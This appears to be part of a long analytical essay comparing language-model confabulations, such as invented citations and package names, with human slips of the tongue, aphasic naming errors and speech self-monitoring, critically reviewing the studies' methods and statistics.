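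*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* calls this a chimeric reference, meaning a combination of plausible elements, some from real publications, that describes a publication that doesn't exist. The definition doesn't require the elements to come from more than one real publication. Among 9,012 references, the re-check found nine chimeric ones and four that led to no real work. Under the stricter rule, which does require more than one source, all nine look like near misses because each leads back to a single real work.

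One of the nine is close to a blend. It attaches the name of ContrastiveMix, a real method for searching documents across languages, to spoken language understanding. Another of the nine distorts a real paper on the same subject, but spoken language understanding is a whole field of research, so the topic doesn't identify a particular paper as a parent.

Whether the false references in *Testing Our Foundations* are blends depends on what counts as a parent. Of the 30, 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors, and 13 matched no publication. Even a reference to a nonexistent paper can name a real researcher. One credited an imaginary study of novice programmers' mistakes to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, who co-wrote *Testing Our Foundations*. The second parent should therefore be a particular work, because if a researcher's name were enough, almost any plausible reference would be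 a blend.

### How closely false citations resemble real papers

Many people may have handled the references in a published paper. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected citations directly from ten models, asking for papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers but to cite only those they were confident existed, so a model that knew fewer than eight suitable papers could not follow both instructions.

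The models produced 69,557 citations. Naser's software looked each one up in three databases and scored its best match from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 60\,T + 20\,A + 20\,Y$$

Here $T$ is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of different words in both, $A$ is the overlap between the authors, and $Y$ is the agreement between the years. Naser counted the 40,529 citations with scores of 80 or more as real and classed the other 29,028 as hallucinated. The label is too broad, because the highest-scoring group among them consists mostly of real papers:

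| Score | Naser's label | Share of the 29,028 | Share without the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probably real | 58.3% | – |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% | 74% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% | 11% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% | 14% |

To check the scores, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for samples from each level. It judged 71 of 75 "probably real" citations to be genuine. If this group is not counted as false, the false share of all the models' citations falls from 42% to 17%, and near misses make up about three-quarters of the false ones. Some of the citations still counted as false are also real, since the search found 8 of the 75 sampled citations that had scored below 65.

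Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers instead of inventing new ones. The score is weak evidence for this because an invented title can score high just by sharing words with a real title on the same topic. One of Naser's topics was "machine learning for structural health monitoring". Take two hypothetical titles from the same year: a model makes up "Machine Learning Methods for Structural Health Monitoring", and the database contains "Machine Learning for Structural Health Monitoring: A Review". They share six of nine different words, which is worth 40 points, and the matching year adds 20. The invented citation would count as a near miss even with no authors in common. Scoring deliberately invented titles on the same topics would show how often this happens.

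The score also can't detect blends, because it compares each citation with one paper at a time. A citation that combined one paper's title with another paper's authors would score 60 and count as a near miss. If the year matched the title, it would score 80 and count as real. The reference that credited a real computing education paper to three prominent researchers would have passed this way. All 75 of the sampled citations with scores of 80 or more were genuine, so such cases are probably uncommon. The label "distant chimera" doesn't cover them, because it means only that a citation doesn't look much like any one paper.

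When a prompt was repeated three times, citations that a model gave only once matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Most false citations therefore change from one attempt to the next, as we would expect if the model were guessing. But the result would be similar if the model garbled the same paper differently each time, since each new wording would look like a new citation.

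Naser also argues that prompts cause false citations, because the models gave no false citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request citations. But those prompts explicitly told the models not to cite papers, so the result shows little more than that the models followed instructions.

Near misses may make up a smaller share of errors in stronger models. GPT-5-mini had the lowest error rate of the ten models, and 37% of its unconfirmed citations were distant chimeras, compared with 29% for GPT-5-nano and 1–3% for nearly all the others. The two GPT-5 models made too few errors to affect the totals much. Naser did not test the largest models of the time or those that specialize in reasoning.

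### A hand count that found mostly inventions

Ansari (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. Ansari sorted 100 false citations from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classed 66 as total fabrications. Another 27 mixed real and false details. Four had the identifier of an unrelated real paper, two contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had an invented title that suited a researcher who may be real.

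Part of the disagreement comes from sampling. Naser examined everything the models wrote. Ansari's 100 citations came from GPTZero, a company whose software flags references it can't find online for its staff to check. A search for a citation that nearly matches a real paper will often find that paper, and the staff may attribute the remaining differences to ordinary carelessness. A reference with no real counterpart is more likely to stay on the list. Nobody knows which models wrote these citations, or how much the papers' authors changed them.

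The rest of the difference comes from scoring, because Ansari checked whether the cited paper existed, while Naser measured how closely any paper in the databases resembled it. For example, Ansari counted a reference to a nonexistent 2023 paper about recognizing objects with event cameras as a total fabrication. By Naser's formula, it would be a near miss if any 2023 paper in the databases shared enough title words with it to make $T$ one half. Neither measured how much resemblance to expect by chance, so neither 14% nor 66% is a reliable estimate of how often models invent references from nothing.

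Ansari was also the only coder, and the categories overlap. A total fabrication should share nothing with any real work, yet at least one carries a working identifier. Ansari recorded identifiers that lead to the wrong paper as a secondary feature of 29 citations and regards them as a way to make a false reference look verifiable. For preprints, chance is a simpler explanation. The preprint server arXiv numbers each month's papers in order, so almost any number in the right range belongs to a real paper. That paper is not a parent of the false reference. By contrast, two of the chimeric references in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

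The best candidate for a blend is one of Ansari's 27 mixed cases, a citation that attributes "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" to nine power engineers. The nine did write a paper together in 2020, but with a different title and publication details. Because all nine names match, that paper is certainly one source of the citation. The title might come from a second paper, but it consists of standard terms, so a search would probably find similar titles even if none of them was the source.

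Another of the total fabrications was probably copied into the NeurIPS paper, not invented for it. An earlier preprint by other researchers contained the same false reference, which they later corrected. Ansari suggests that a model learned it from the preprint, though an author could also have copied it by hand.

Systems that search the web could provide clearer evidence, because they can keep a record of what they read. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten such systems led nowhere and had no archived copy, so these addresses had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues suggest that some systems blend patterns from the addresses of pages they have retrieved, but did not test this. With a complete record, a coder could look for both parents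 of an invented address among the retrieved pages instead of the whole web, and a match would be much stronger evidence of a blend.

### Real names in the wrong role

Programmers build software from packages, bundles of code that they download by name from public registries. When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and use it to distribute malicious code. Package names are useful for studying errors because they are short and researchers can check them against a nearly complete list.

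In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) had six models each complete 2,794 programming tasks in Rust, a language whose packages are called "crates". Of the 48,494 crate names extracted from the code, 10,779 (22%) were not on the researchers' list of real crates.

In 45.47% of these cases, the name belonged to a real module, which is a section of a library. Rust code has to import a module or give its full path before using it. If the code does neither, the module looks like a separate package. The name is right and only the import or path is missing, so this error is neither a blend nor a substitution.

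Some of these cases may not be errors. Once a program has imported a module, it can correctly use the bare name. The study's software treats the first part of any path in the code as a package name, and its published rules don't mention a check for an earlier import. The way researchers classify names can greatly change the measured error rate. For Python code from eight models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average error rate of 24.7%, or 32.3% if standard library modules count as false packages.

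Five of the ten most common false names are names of standard Rust data types with an extra "t" in front, and they account for 1,348 of the ten names' 4,508 occurrences. Programmers write a tab as a backslash followed by "t". The software may have lost the backslash and attached the "t" to the next word, in which case the models never wrote these names. Such artefacts can far outnumber the real errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of references were untraceable, largely because its software had run identifiers together with the text after them. The corrected version reported that 0.14% were fabricated.

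Zheng and colleagues then excluded the module cases and measured the edit distance between the other names and real packages. Edit distance is the smallest number of single characters that one must add, remove or replace to turn one name into another. Of the occurrences, 86.48% were within five edits of a real name, and 40.78% were within two. But this analysis covers 13,332 occurrences, while the main experiment produced only 10,779 false names, of which about 5,900 should remain without the module cases. The extra occurrences may come from further runs with different model sizes and settings, but they don't explain the difference in the paper.

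Even with correct counts, five edits would be a very loose standard. Replacing every letter turns "house" into "plant" in five edits, so any false five-letter name passes if the registry contains one real name of that length. Longer names are harder to match by accident, but a large registry makes accidental matches more likely. Zheng and colleagues also note that most of the closest matches share a beginning or an ending with the real name, which is to be expected when two names differ by three characters or fewer. The study needs a baseline, such as the distances for made-up names of the same length and style.

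The real package with the most similar name may not be the source of a false one. In about a third of the 13,332 cases, the false name lacked a hyphen that the real one had, like "icecream" for "ice-cream". But at least one of the study's examples is also the name of a data type in Rust's own library, written without capitals. Because the letters match exactly, the data type is a better candidate for the source than a package whose name differs by a hyphen.

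Among the non-module names that occurred more than ten times, 38.9% belonged to programming languages other than Rust or to systems such as Windows. A model that uses a Python package's name where a Rust package's name should go has made a substitution, much like a bilingual speaker who uses a word from the wrong language. A search limited to Rust packages would not find the Python package and might classify the name as a near miss.

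None of these measurements tests for blends, since each compares a false name with a single real one. Finding two real names that could be the parents of a false one would be easy, because thousands of packages share endings such as "utils" or "parser". A fair test could follow Coppock's work on blended phrases by recombining the parts of the false names at random. If models blend the names of related packages, the parents of the false names they produce should serve the same purpose more often than the parents of the random combinations. Most human blends have parents related in meaning, so this difference should be large if models blend names the way people blend words.

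In the example of the cellist and the botanist from Uppsala, blends came from random draws, so a higher temperature would have produced more of them. But in Rust, varying the temperature from 0 to 2 made no significant difference to four models' error rates. Random draws therefore can't explain most of these errors. Either the model's most likely choice is already wrong, or the software that extracts the names creates the error.

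### Names that several models invent

False package names in Python and JavaScript tend to be less similar to real ones than those in Rust. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. False names made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and higher temperatures often led to more of them. According to a summary by the security company Socket, 13% of the false names were one edit away from a real package name, and 38% were moderately similar. Nearly half were six or more edits away, compared with less than 14% in Rust.

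Zheng and colleagues suggest that Rust's more uniform naming conventions explain the gap. The extra letters and lower-cased type names in their data could also explain part of it. Their percentages count every occurrence, so a few very common names strongly affect the results.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeats the Python and JavaScript study with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The November 2026 version checks each name against the live registries, with two methods and on two occasions. It finds false names in 3.6–5.0% of package mentions, about the same rate as the best commercial models had in the earlier study.

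All five models invented the same 104 names. An earlier version had reported 127, but 26 of those names came only from correct code. Python programmers sometimes install a package under one name and import it under another, as when they install "scikit-learn" but import "sklearn". Churilov had counted such import names as false packages. The same confusion between a name and its role affects the Rust figures.

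Coincidence can't explain an overlap of this size. The five models produced 2,282 different false names between them. If each had picked 700 of these at random (Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 605), we would expect only about six names to appear in all five lists:

$$2{,}282 \times \left(\frac{700}{2{,}282}\right)^5 \approx 6$$

The shared names are also the most frequent. They make up less than 5% of the distinct false names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 false mentions (42%).

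Churilov suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by an informal name, and that they may also extend naming conventions too far. Four of the shared names, including "@ember/service", are real names used in the wrong role, as in Rust. They refer to parts of Ember, a JavaScript framework that supplies them only inside its main package, so a programmer can't install them separately.

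Resemblance to real packages is a less useful clue. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package. Churilov no longer uses a two-edit limit because it matches 81 of the names, and such matches mean little when millions of packages are registered. The one-edit figure also lacks a baseline for how many names would match by chance.

Alderete defines slips as nonhabitual, but an error that five separately trained models all make looks more like a habit. Different speakers sometimes make the same slip, because "dinner" competes with "lunch" for everyone, but each speaker nearly always gets the word right. Churilov ran each prompt once per model, so the data don't show whether a model that gave a false name would usually have given the right one.

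The shared errors must come from something the models have in common, such as training text, naming conventions or the prompts. Language models wrote about half of the prompts, and false names made up 4.8–5.4% of package mentions in answers to those, compared with 2.3–3.1% in answers to questions that programmers had asked online. A prompt that describes a task in the right words may suggest the same obvious name to every model, even if no published package has that name.

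## Do models confuse words that sound or look alike?

Many false package names resemble real ones, but studies of these names didn't measure how much resemblance to expect by chance. Without that baseline, they can't test Prediction 4, that wrong words look or sound like the right ones more often than meaning and chance can explain.

Speakers retrieve the sounds of a word in a separate step, where similar-sounding words can interfere. Text models have no such step, but they learn a surprising amount about pronunciation from text, and this knowledge could affect which words they choose.

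### What a text model learns about sound

Developers choose a model's tokens by how often strings of letters occur, without regard to pronunciation. The model receives each token as a number in a list, without its letters, so at the start of training its representation of "cat" is no more similar to that of "cap" than to that of "Tuesday".

Text does contain clues to pronunciation, though. Writers put "an" before "hour" but "a" before "university", and poets rhyme "night" with "kite". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether three small models had learned about pronunciation from the use of "a" and "an". They trained a simple classifier to tell from a token's vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound. The training words were regular ones such as "apple" and "banana", where the first letter gives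 the right answer. The classifier got 129 of 132 exceptions right, including "hour" and "university", so the vectors must carry information about sound as well as spelling.

The models also use this information. Kim and Lee created 500 token vectors that resembled those of ordinary words, and varied only the part that the classifier relied on. As they moved that part from a value typical of consonants to one typical of vowels, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". These tokens weren't in the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorized an article for each.

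Word vectors also contain information about other sounds. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) studied a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They could read off the sounds of about 96% of single-token words from the words' vectors, compared with 42% from random vectors. When they shifted the vector for "leet" towards the vowel of "let", the model's suggested rhymes tended to change to match the new vowel. They also found an attention head that raises the scores of similar-sounding tokens when the model has to rhyme.

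Models' knowledge of how words sound has gaps. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tried to predict from models' internal states whether two words rhyme, using pairs whose spelling offers few clues. At the best layers of the best models, they were right about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting a slash between the letters, which forces a model to read them one by one, raised the best result for Llama 3.1 from 80% to 85%. According to *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of Chinese, a model may recall how words are pronounced and still struggle to judge whether they sound alike. Kim and Lee likewise found that the word forms models choose don't always match their answers to direct questions about sound.

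What matters for prediction 4 is whether similar-sounding words compete when a model chooses a word for its meaning. They could do so at the last step, where the model compares its final vector $h$ with a vector $e_i$ for each token. Apart from some rescaling, the score is

$$z_i = h \cdot e_i$$

In Kim and Lee's models, $e_i$ is the same vector that represents the token in the input, so it contains information about both meaning and sound. Suppose that when a model names a cat, a related meaning adds three points to a word's score and a similar sound adds one (these numbers are invented). The softmax then makes "cap" 2.7 times as likely as an unrelated word, "dog" 20 times and "rat" 55 times. This model would rarely produce "cap", but it would produce "rat" more often than "dog", so it would show the mixed-error effect without any feedback from sounds to words.

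### Naming errors after brain damage

People with aphasia make naming errors far more often than other speakers, so they provide much more data. One standard measure, the Philadelphia Naming Test, has 175 pictures. Scorers sort the responses by whether they are real words and whether they resemble the target in meaning or sound. The rule for sound is loose. For example, a word counts as similar if it shares its first sound, last sound or stressed vowel with the target.

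Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, gave this test to a damaged model and compared its errors with those of 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. The model, LLaVA 1.6, joins an image-recognition system to a language model with 13 billion parameters. The team left the image system alone and added noise to one of the language model's 40 layers at a time, replacing each affected weight $w$ with

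$$w' = w(1+\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is severe damage. Even at the lowest setting, about 18% of the affected weights change sign. The team varied the layer, the amount of noise and the share of the layer affected, which gave 4,000 settings, and ran each with 50 different sets of random numbers.

The table uses the paper's examples of responses to a picture of a butterfly. The figures for the model combine all the noise settings.

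| Response | Category | Patients | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "butterfly" | Correct | 47.3% | 39.9% |
| "moth" | Related in meaning | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| "buttercup" | Form-related | 11.6% | 2.1% |
| "dragonfly" | Mixed | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| "table" | Unrelated | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| "flitterfly" | Neologism (not a word) | 8.0% | 21.1% |
| None, or a description | No response | 21.9% | 27.2% |

For each patient, the team then searched all 200,000 runs for the one with the most similar mix of responses. They found a run that matched in all seven categories for 79.5% of patients, and in at least six for 97.8%.

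These matches are easier to achieve than they sound. The team counted a category as matched if the run's score differed from the patient's by no more than a person's score might vary between two tests. For neologisms, this allowed a difference of about 23 responses. The average patient produced 14, so a run with none would have matched that patient. Choosing the best of 50 sets of random numbers also made matching easier. When the team used the typical result for each setting instead, the share of patients matched in at least six categories fell from 97.8% to 55.8%.

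A comparison with artificial data gives a fairer idea of how closely the damaged model resembles patients. The team drew five noise settings at random and found that at least one matched a given patient in six or more categories for 34.9% of patients. When the team instead drew the count for each category independently, which removed any connection between the categories, the figure was 25.8%. The model's errors therefore combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but its advantage over the artificial data is modest.

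### Too few sound-alike words

Form-related errors were the main exception. They averaged 38% of responses (67 of 175) among patients who made them more than any other error. In the model, they peaked at about 8%, even with damage to the most susceptible layer. All but six patients had a model run that matched their results in at least six categories, and four of those six made mostly form-related errors.

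In the paper's example of such an error, the model wrote "Pair" for "pear". A patient could not make this error aloud, because the two words sound the same. The error suggests that sound can occasionally affect the model's choice of word, but one example can't show how often.

The published counts allow a better test. If similar sounds make a word more likely to intrude, they should do so whether or not the word is also related in meaning. Yang and colleagues re-scored the model's form-related and mixed errors with pronunciations from a dictionary. Using the re-scored figures, we can calculate what share of the wrong words sounded like the target:

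| Wrong words | Patients | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the target in meaning | 18% | 20% |
| Unrelated in meaning | 65% | 17% |

When patients said a word with an unrelated meaning, it usually sounded like the target. Some of these errors may have been slips of individual sounds that happened to produce a real word. In the model, the share of wrong words that sounded like the target was about the same whether or not their meanings were related to it, as we would expect if sound made no difference and some words counted as similar by chance.

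The scoring rule is loose enough that chance is a plausible explanation. If the first sound, the last sound and the stressed vowel each matched by chance 7% of the time (an invented figure), about 20% of unrelated words would pass. The paper doesn't report the real chance rate, which could be higher or lower. The model's figures are also approximate, because the re-scoring didn't cover some categories. It did show that some of the supposed neologisms were real words. If all of these sounded like the target and had unrelated meanings, the 17% would rise to 33%, which is still half the patients' share.

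The model produced many more nonwords that resembled the target. After the team removed shortened targets and formatting errors, these nonwords made up 7.6% of all responses, but only about a third kept at least half of the target's sounds. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model has some access to the sounds of words but can't look up real words by sound. Some of these nonwords may have another explanation. If a word takes several tokens, a damaged model might get the first one right and the next one wrong. The result would share its opening sounds with the target, even though the model had only mixed up pieces of spelling.

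### Which pictures cause which errors

A model could make the same proportions of errors as a patient but on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the errors picture by picture in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They used the same model, 88 patients and about 37 million naming attempts. They also separated nonwords that sound like the target from other neologisms, which made eight categories.

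For each category, they ranked the pictures by how often patients gave that kind of response, and again by how often the model did. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Response | Correlation between patients and model |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
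| Mixed | 0.41 |
| Sound-related nonword | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning | 0.32 |
| Form-related | 0.11 |
| Other neologism | 0.08 |

The first six correlations were statistically significant and the last two were not. The team argues that this supports the idea that people produce words in two steps, choosing among meanings and assembling sounds. In their view, LLaVA chooses among meanings as people do, so it tends to make errors of meaning on the same pictures as people. Because it has no step for assembling sounds, its sound errors don't follow the human pattern.

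The result fits that account less neatly than the division into six and two suggests, because sound-related nonwords aligned even though they are errors of sound in Dell's model. The team had made no firm prediction about these nonwords, so either outcome would have suited the theory. The team suggests that both patients and the language model produce them when pictures are hard to name, but for different reasons.

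The same explanation could apply to the other categories. A picture of a stethoscope is hard for both the patients and the model, so both will make more errors of several kinds on it. That would produce positive correlations even if the errors had nothing else in common. Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most common error on a picture was never also the model's.

The difference between the correlations for errors of meaning and form-related errors is also not well established. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for form-related errors), and the paper doesn't test the difference directly.

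When only layer 19 was damaged, the correlation for form-related errors reached 0.27. This was the highest of 40 layers, so it may be partly due to chance. But elsewhere in the study, a correlation of this size across the 175 pictures has a p-value of about 0.0003, which is still only about 0.01 after multiplying by 40 to account for the number of layers. The team writes that finding such alignment in a model trained only on text would challenge its account, and the layer 19 result is a hint of it.

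The prediction about form-related errors wasn't entirely new either. The first study had already found that the model made too few of them, and the second presents this anomaly as something the theory predicts. But the second study also tested whether the errors would fall on the same pictures, which was still an open question.

Some errors also came from failing to recognize the picture rather than from language. LLaVA almost never recognized the pictures of a ball, an iron or a rake, and mostly gave unrelated words for them. The first study left out the 17 pictures that the undamaged model got wrong, but the second kept all 175. This problem was minor. When the team removed the 13 pictures on which patients and model differed most, the correlation for correct answers rose from 0.50 to 0.56, and the two weak categories stayed weak.

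A more serious problem is that the result depends on the software. To test four smaller models, the team wrote a second program that could add noise to several kinds of model. Each smaller model aligned with patients in only one or two categories, and LLaVA did no better when the team ran it through the same program. Under this program, damaged models mostly gave unrelated words and made almost no errors of meaning. A finding about how a model chooses words should hold under both programs, so the pattern of six and two is weak evidence about language models in general until somebody explains the difference.

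### Mixed errors as errors of meaning

In people, mixed errors are the main evidence that sounds influence the choice of a word. Yang and colleagues looked at what the model was doing when it made them. For each response, they recorded the ten highest probabilities for the first token and calculated several measures of how evenly the model had spread them. One measure is flatness:

$$\text{flatness} = \frac{(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{10})^{1/10}}{(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{10})/10}$$

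It is close to 0 when one token dominates and equals 1 when all ten are equally likely. Its average was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for errors of meaning and also for mixed errors, 0.59 for unrelated words, 0.65 for form-related errors and 0.83 for neologisms.

Mixed errors, like errors of meaning, therefore occurred when a few candidates stood out, whereas form-related errors occurred when no candidate stood out much. On all six measures together, form-related errors were much closer to unrelated words (a distance of 0.67) than to mixed errors (2.80). This supports the idea that the model's form-related errors are mostly random words that happen to share a sound with the target.

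The averages come from noise settings in which a given error was the most common, not from individual errors. Mixed errors and errors of meaning may therefore seem similar partly because the same settings produce both.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a system can produce mixed errors without any influence from sound. The scoring rule alone makes this likely. LLaVA almost never named the picture of slippers correctly, and its most common errors on that picture were mixed. If it had answered "sandals", the answer would have counted as mixed because both words begin with "s", although the model might only have mistaken the slippers for sandals.

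The team also says that the model makes no more mixed errors than chance would predict, but gives no chance rate. The shares calculated above are consistent with this, since about a fifth of the model's meaning-related errors also sounded like the target, barely more than among its unrelated words. We would expect a larger difference if similar sound added a point to the score of words like "rat", as in the invented example.

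### Do damaged models behave like patients?

Naming a picture in one word leaves little room for other kinds of failure. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) tested five text models on a wider range of tasks, including describing scenes and repeating sentences. The researchers damaged the models by setting weights to zero, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each response for symptoms of aphasia. Gemini also checked 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

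The same symptoms appeared in people and models, but in very different amounts:

| Symptom | Human speech | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the models and in people. In a smaller set of texts that experts had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did. Some of this difference comes from Roll and colleagues' use of greedy decoding, which encourages loops. They found that the pattern of combinations changed with other decoding methods. Even so, their results make it hard to use a damaged model as a substitute for a patient.

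One similarity is the order of processing. People choose a word before they retrieve its sounds. Roll and colleagues found that damage to a model's early layers caused more problems of grammar and meaning, while problems of sound were most common when the damage was about 60% of the way through the model. But layers near the end of any text model must select particular tokens, so damage there would garble spelling even if the model didn't represent sound.

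Damaged models can also fail in ways that no patient does. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) calls these failures "model scrambles", which include loops, stray brackets and repeated formulas. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish scrambles from ordinary speech and from three groups of aphasia. The classifier was right about 83% of the time on new transcripts, although its training data included only 259 scrambles.

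The team then used the classifier to search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model sound aphasic. They tried 11 models, two storytelling or instruction tasks and three targets: aphasia in general, the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia and the fluent but incoherent speech of Wernicke's aphasia. The search succeeded in 54 of the 66 combinations and produced scrambled text in the other 12.

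The resemblance to aphasia was fragile. When the models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage answered other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. In a typical set of switched-off heads, turning a single head back on usually made the aphasia-like speech disappear, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles and only 13% resembled normal speech. Like the search for the best of 200,000 noisy runs, this search shows that damaged models can produce human-like errors, among many other kinds of output, but it doesn't show that models usually fail this way.

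### Models that work normally

The two naming studies suggest that words which merely sound like the target have little or no advantage in LLaVA, but they measured this only after damaging the model by adding noise to its weights. Confabulations come from undamaged models, and for those there is little evidence on prediction 4. The undamaged LLaVA misnamed 17 of the 175 pictures, but the first study excluded those errors instead of classifying them, and 17 errors would have been too few to settle much.

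The other evidence is indirect. The head that promotes similar-sounding words was found in a model that had to rhyme, so those words were correct answers. The head may do nothing when a model names a capital city. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places is more direct, because their models were undamaged and names like "Bergadena" disrupted known facts more than random identifiers did. Shared pieces of spelling may cause this interference, but it may also happen because such names look more like places.

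A better test would separate similar spelling, similar sound and shared first tokens, which usually go together. "Cough" and "dough" look alike but sound different, while "night" and "kite" rhyme despite their spelling. Names such as "Lindberg" and "Lindgren" might share a first token, which seems the most likely cause of confusion for a text model. Sound could matter only through what the model has learned about pronunciation.

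Researchers could collect wrong names from ordinary answers, count how many resemble the right name in each of these ways, and compare the counts with those obtained after randomly re-pairing the wrong and right names. If the original pairs shared a first token more often than the random pairs but sounded alike no more often, the errors would be related to form in a way that has no close parallel in human speech errors.

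Models that generate speech directly would allow a fairer comparison with people, because they produce sounds instead of spellings. None of the naming studies tested one. Yang and colleagues propose a related experiment that would add a component trained on speech to a model like LLaVA. They predict that the model would then start to make form-related errors on the same pictures as patients do. The experiment would be more convincing if the model weren't damaged with added noise. If an undamaged model said "cap" for "cat" more often than a text model of similar ability wrote it, that would suggest that sound itself caused the extra errors, since both models would have learned the same spellings.

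## Why people miss some slips

Speakers often catch their own errors. They revise about one utterance in ten, according to *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020). Reanalyses of Meringer's collection found that speakers had corrected 70–80% of their sound errors but only 50–63% of their wrong words. An unnoticed error can mislead people whether it came from a speaker or a language model, so it matters which kinds people miss.

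### Two accounts of self-monitoring

In Levelt's perceptual loop account, speakers listen both to what they say aloud and to their inner speech, the sounds they have planned but not yet spoken. They interpret both with the system they use to understand other people. If the result doesn't match the message they intended, they stop and try again.

Speakers must have some inner check, because they often stop too soon to be reacting to the sound of the error. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that hearing a wrong sound, recognizing it and stopping should take 350–400 milliseconds. In one experiment, interruptions clustered at two points, the first about 140 milliseconds after the error began and the second roughly 500 milliseconds later. Loud noise that masked the speakers' voices didn't reduce the later cluster, even though its timing suggests that those speakers stopped because they heard the error.

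Speakers can also adjust the check. In experiments like the one that produced "darn bore", participants made fewer slips on word pairs such as "tool kits", where swapping the first sounds gives a taboo phrase, than on pairs such as "tool carts". Their skin response rose on the taboo trials even when they made no slip, so they had probably formed the phrase and suppressed it. The bias towards slips that form real words disappears when the surrounding items are nonwords, so it also seems to depend on this check.

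The main rival account, conflict monitoring, needs no inner listener. Nozari and others added it to Dell's model, and in it the error signal comes from production itself. Normally one candidate is far more active than the rest. When several have similar activations, an error is more likely, and the speaker can slow down or stop. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, compares this to a smoke detector, which works without any knowledge of what a fire is.

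In the earlier worked example, "rat" beat "cat" by 0.33 to 0.32. The conflict was high, so this monitor would probably raise an alarm. If "rat" had reached 0.60, it would have been just as wrong, but with little conflict to detect.

In simulations, a suitable threshold caught about half of all errors and gave false alarms on fewer than 1% of correct words. Even that rate could be too high for fluent speakers, who make about one slip per thousand words. A false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would produce two false alarms for every slip caught. Speakers could tolerate this if an alarm only made them hesitate, but not if they started a correction each time. As Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out, the theory doesn't specify what happens after an alarm.

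*Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, a 2020 defence of the comprehension account, notes that opponents of that account also think people check their spoken words by listening. The two sides still disagree about the inner check. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, maintains that comprehension can handle this check too, while Nozari doubts that any single mechanism could do all the monitoring that speech requires.

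### Errors of meaning and errors of sound

If speakers catch errors by understanding their own speech, people who understand others well should also be good at catching their own errors of both meaning and sound. The hardest errors to catch should be those that sound nearly right or still fit the message. In the conflict account, speakers detect competition among words separately from competition among sounds, so a person could catch one kind of error and miss the other, depending on which part of production works well.

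Healthy people notice more errors in other people's speech than in their own, but the proportions of meaning-related and form-related errors they notice are the same in both. This favours the view that people use the same mechanism to detect errors in their own speech and in other people's.

Gauvin and Hartsuiker, however, describe a woman with aphasia who had almost completely lost the ability to understand speech, although her hearing was intact. She corrected, or tried to correct, many of her errors of sound but ignored her errors of meaning. She can't have caught the errors of sound by understanding her own spoken words.

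A second case, that of a man known as G., is less clear. He noticed 60% of errors of meaning in other people's speech, compared with 89% for healthy listeners, but he noticed errors of sound about as well as they did. In his own speech, he successfully repaired 64% of his errors of meaning but only 38% of his errors of sound. Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that his monitoring of sound was impaired only when he spoke. But he often made several attempts to repair an error of sound, so he must have noticed many that he couldn't fix.

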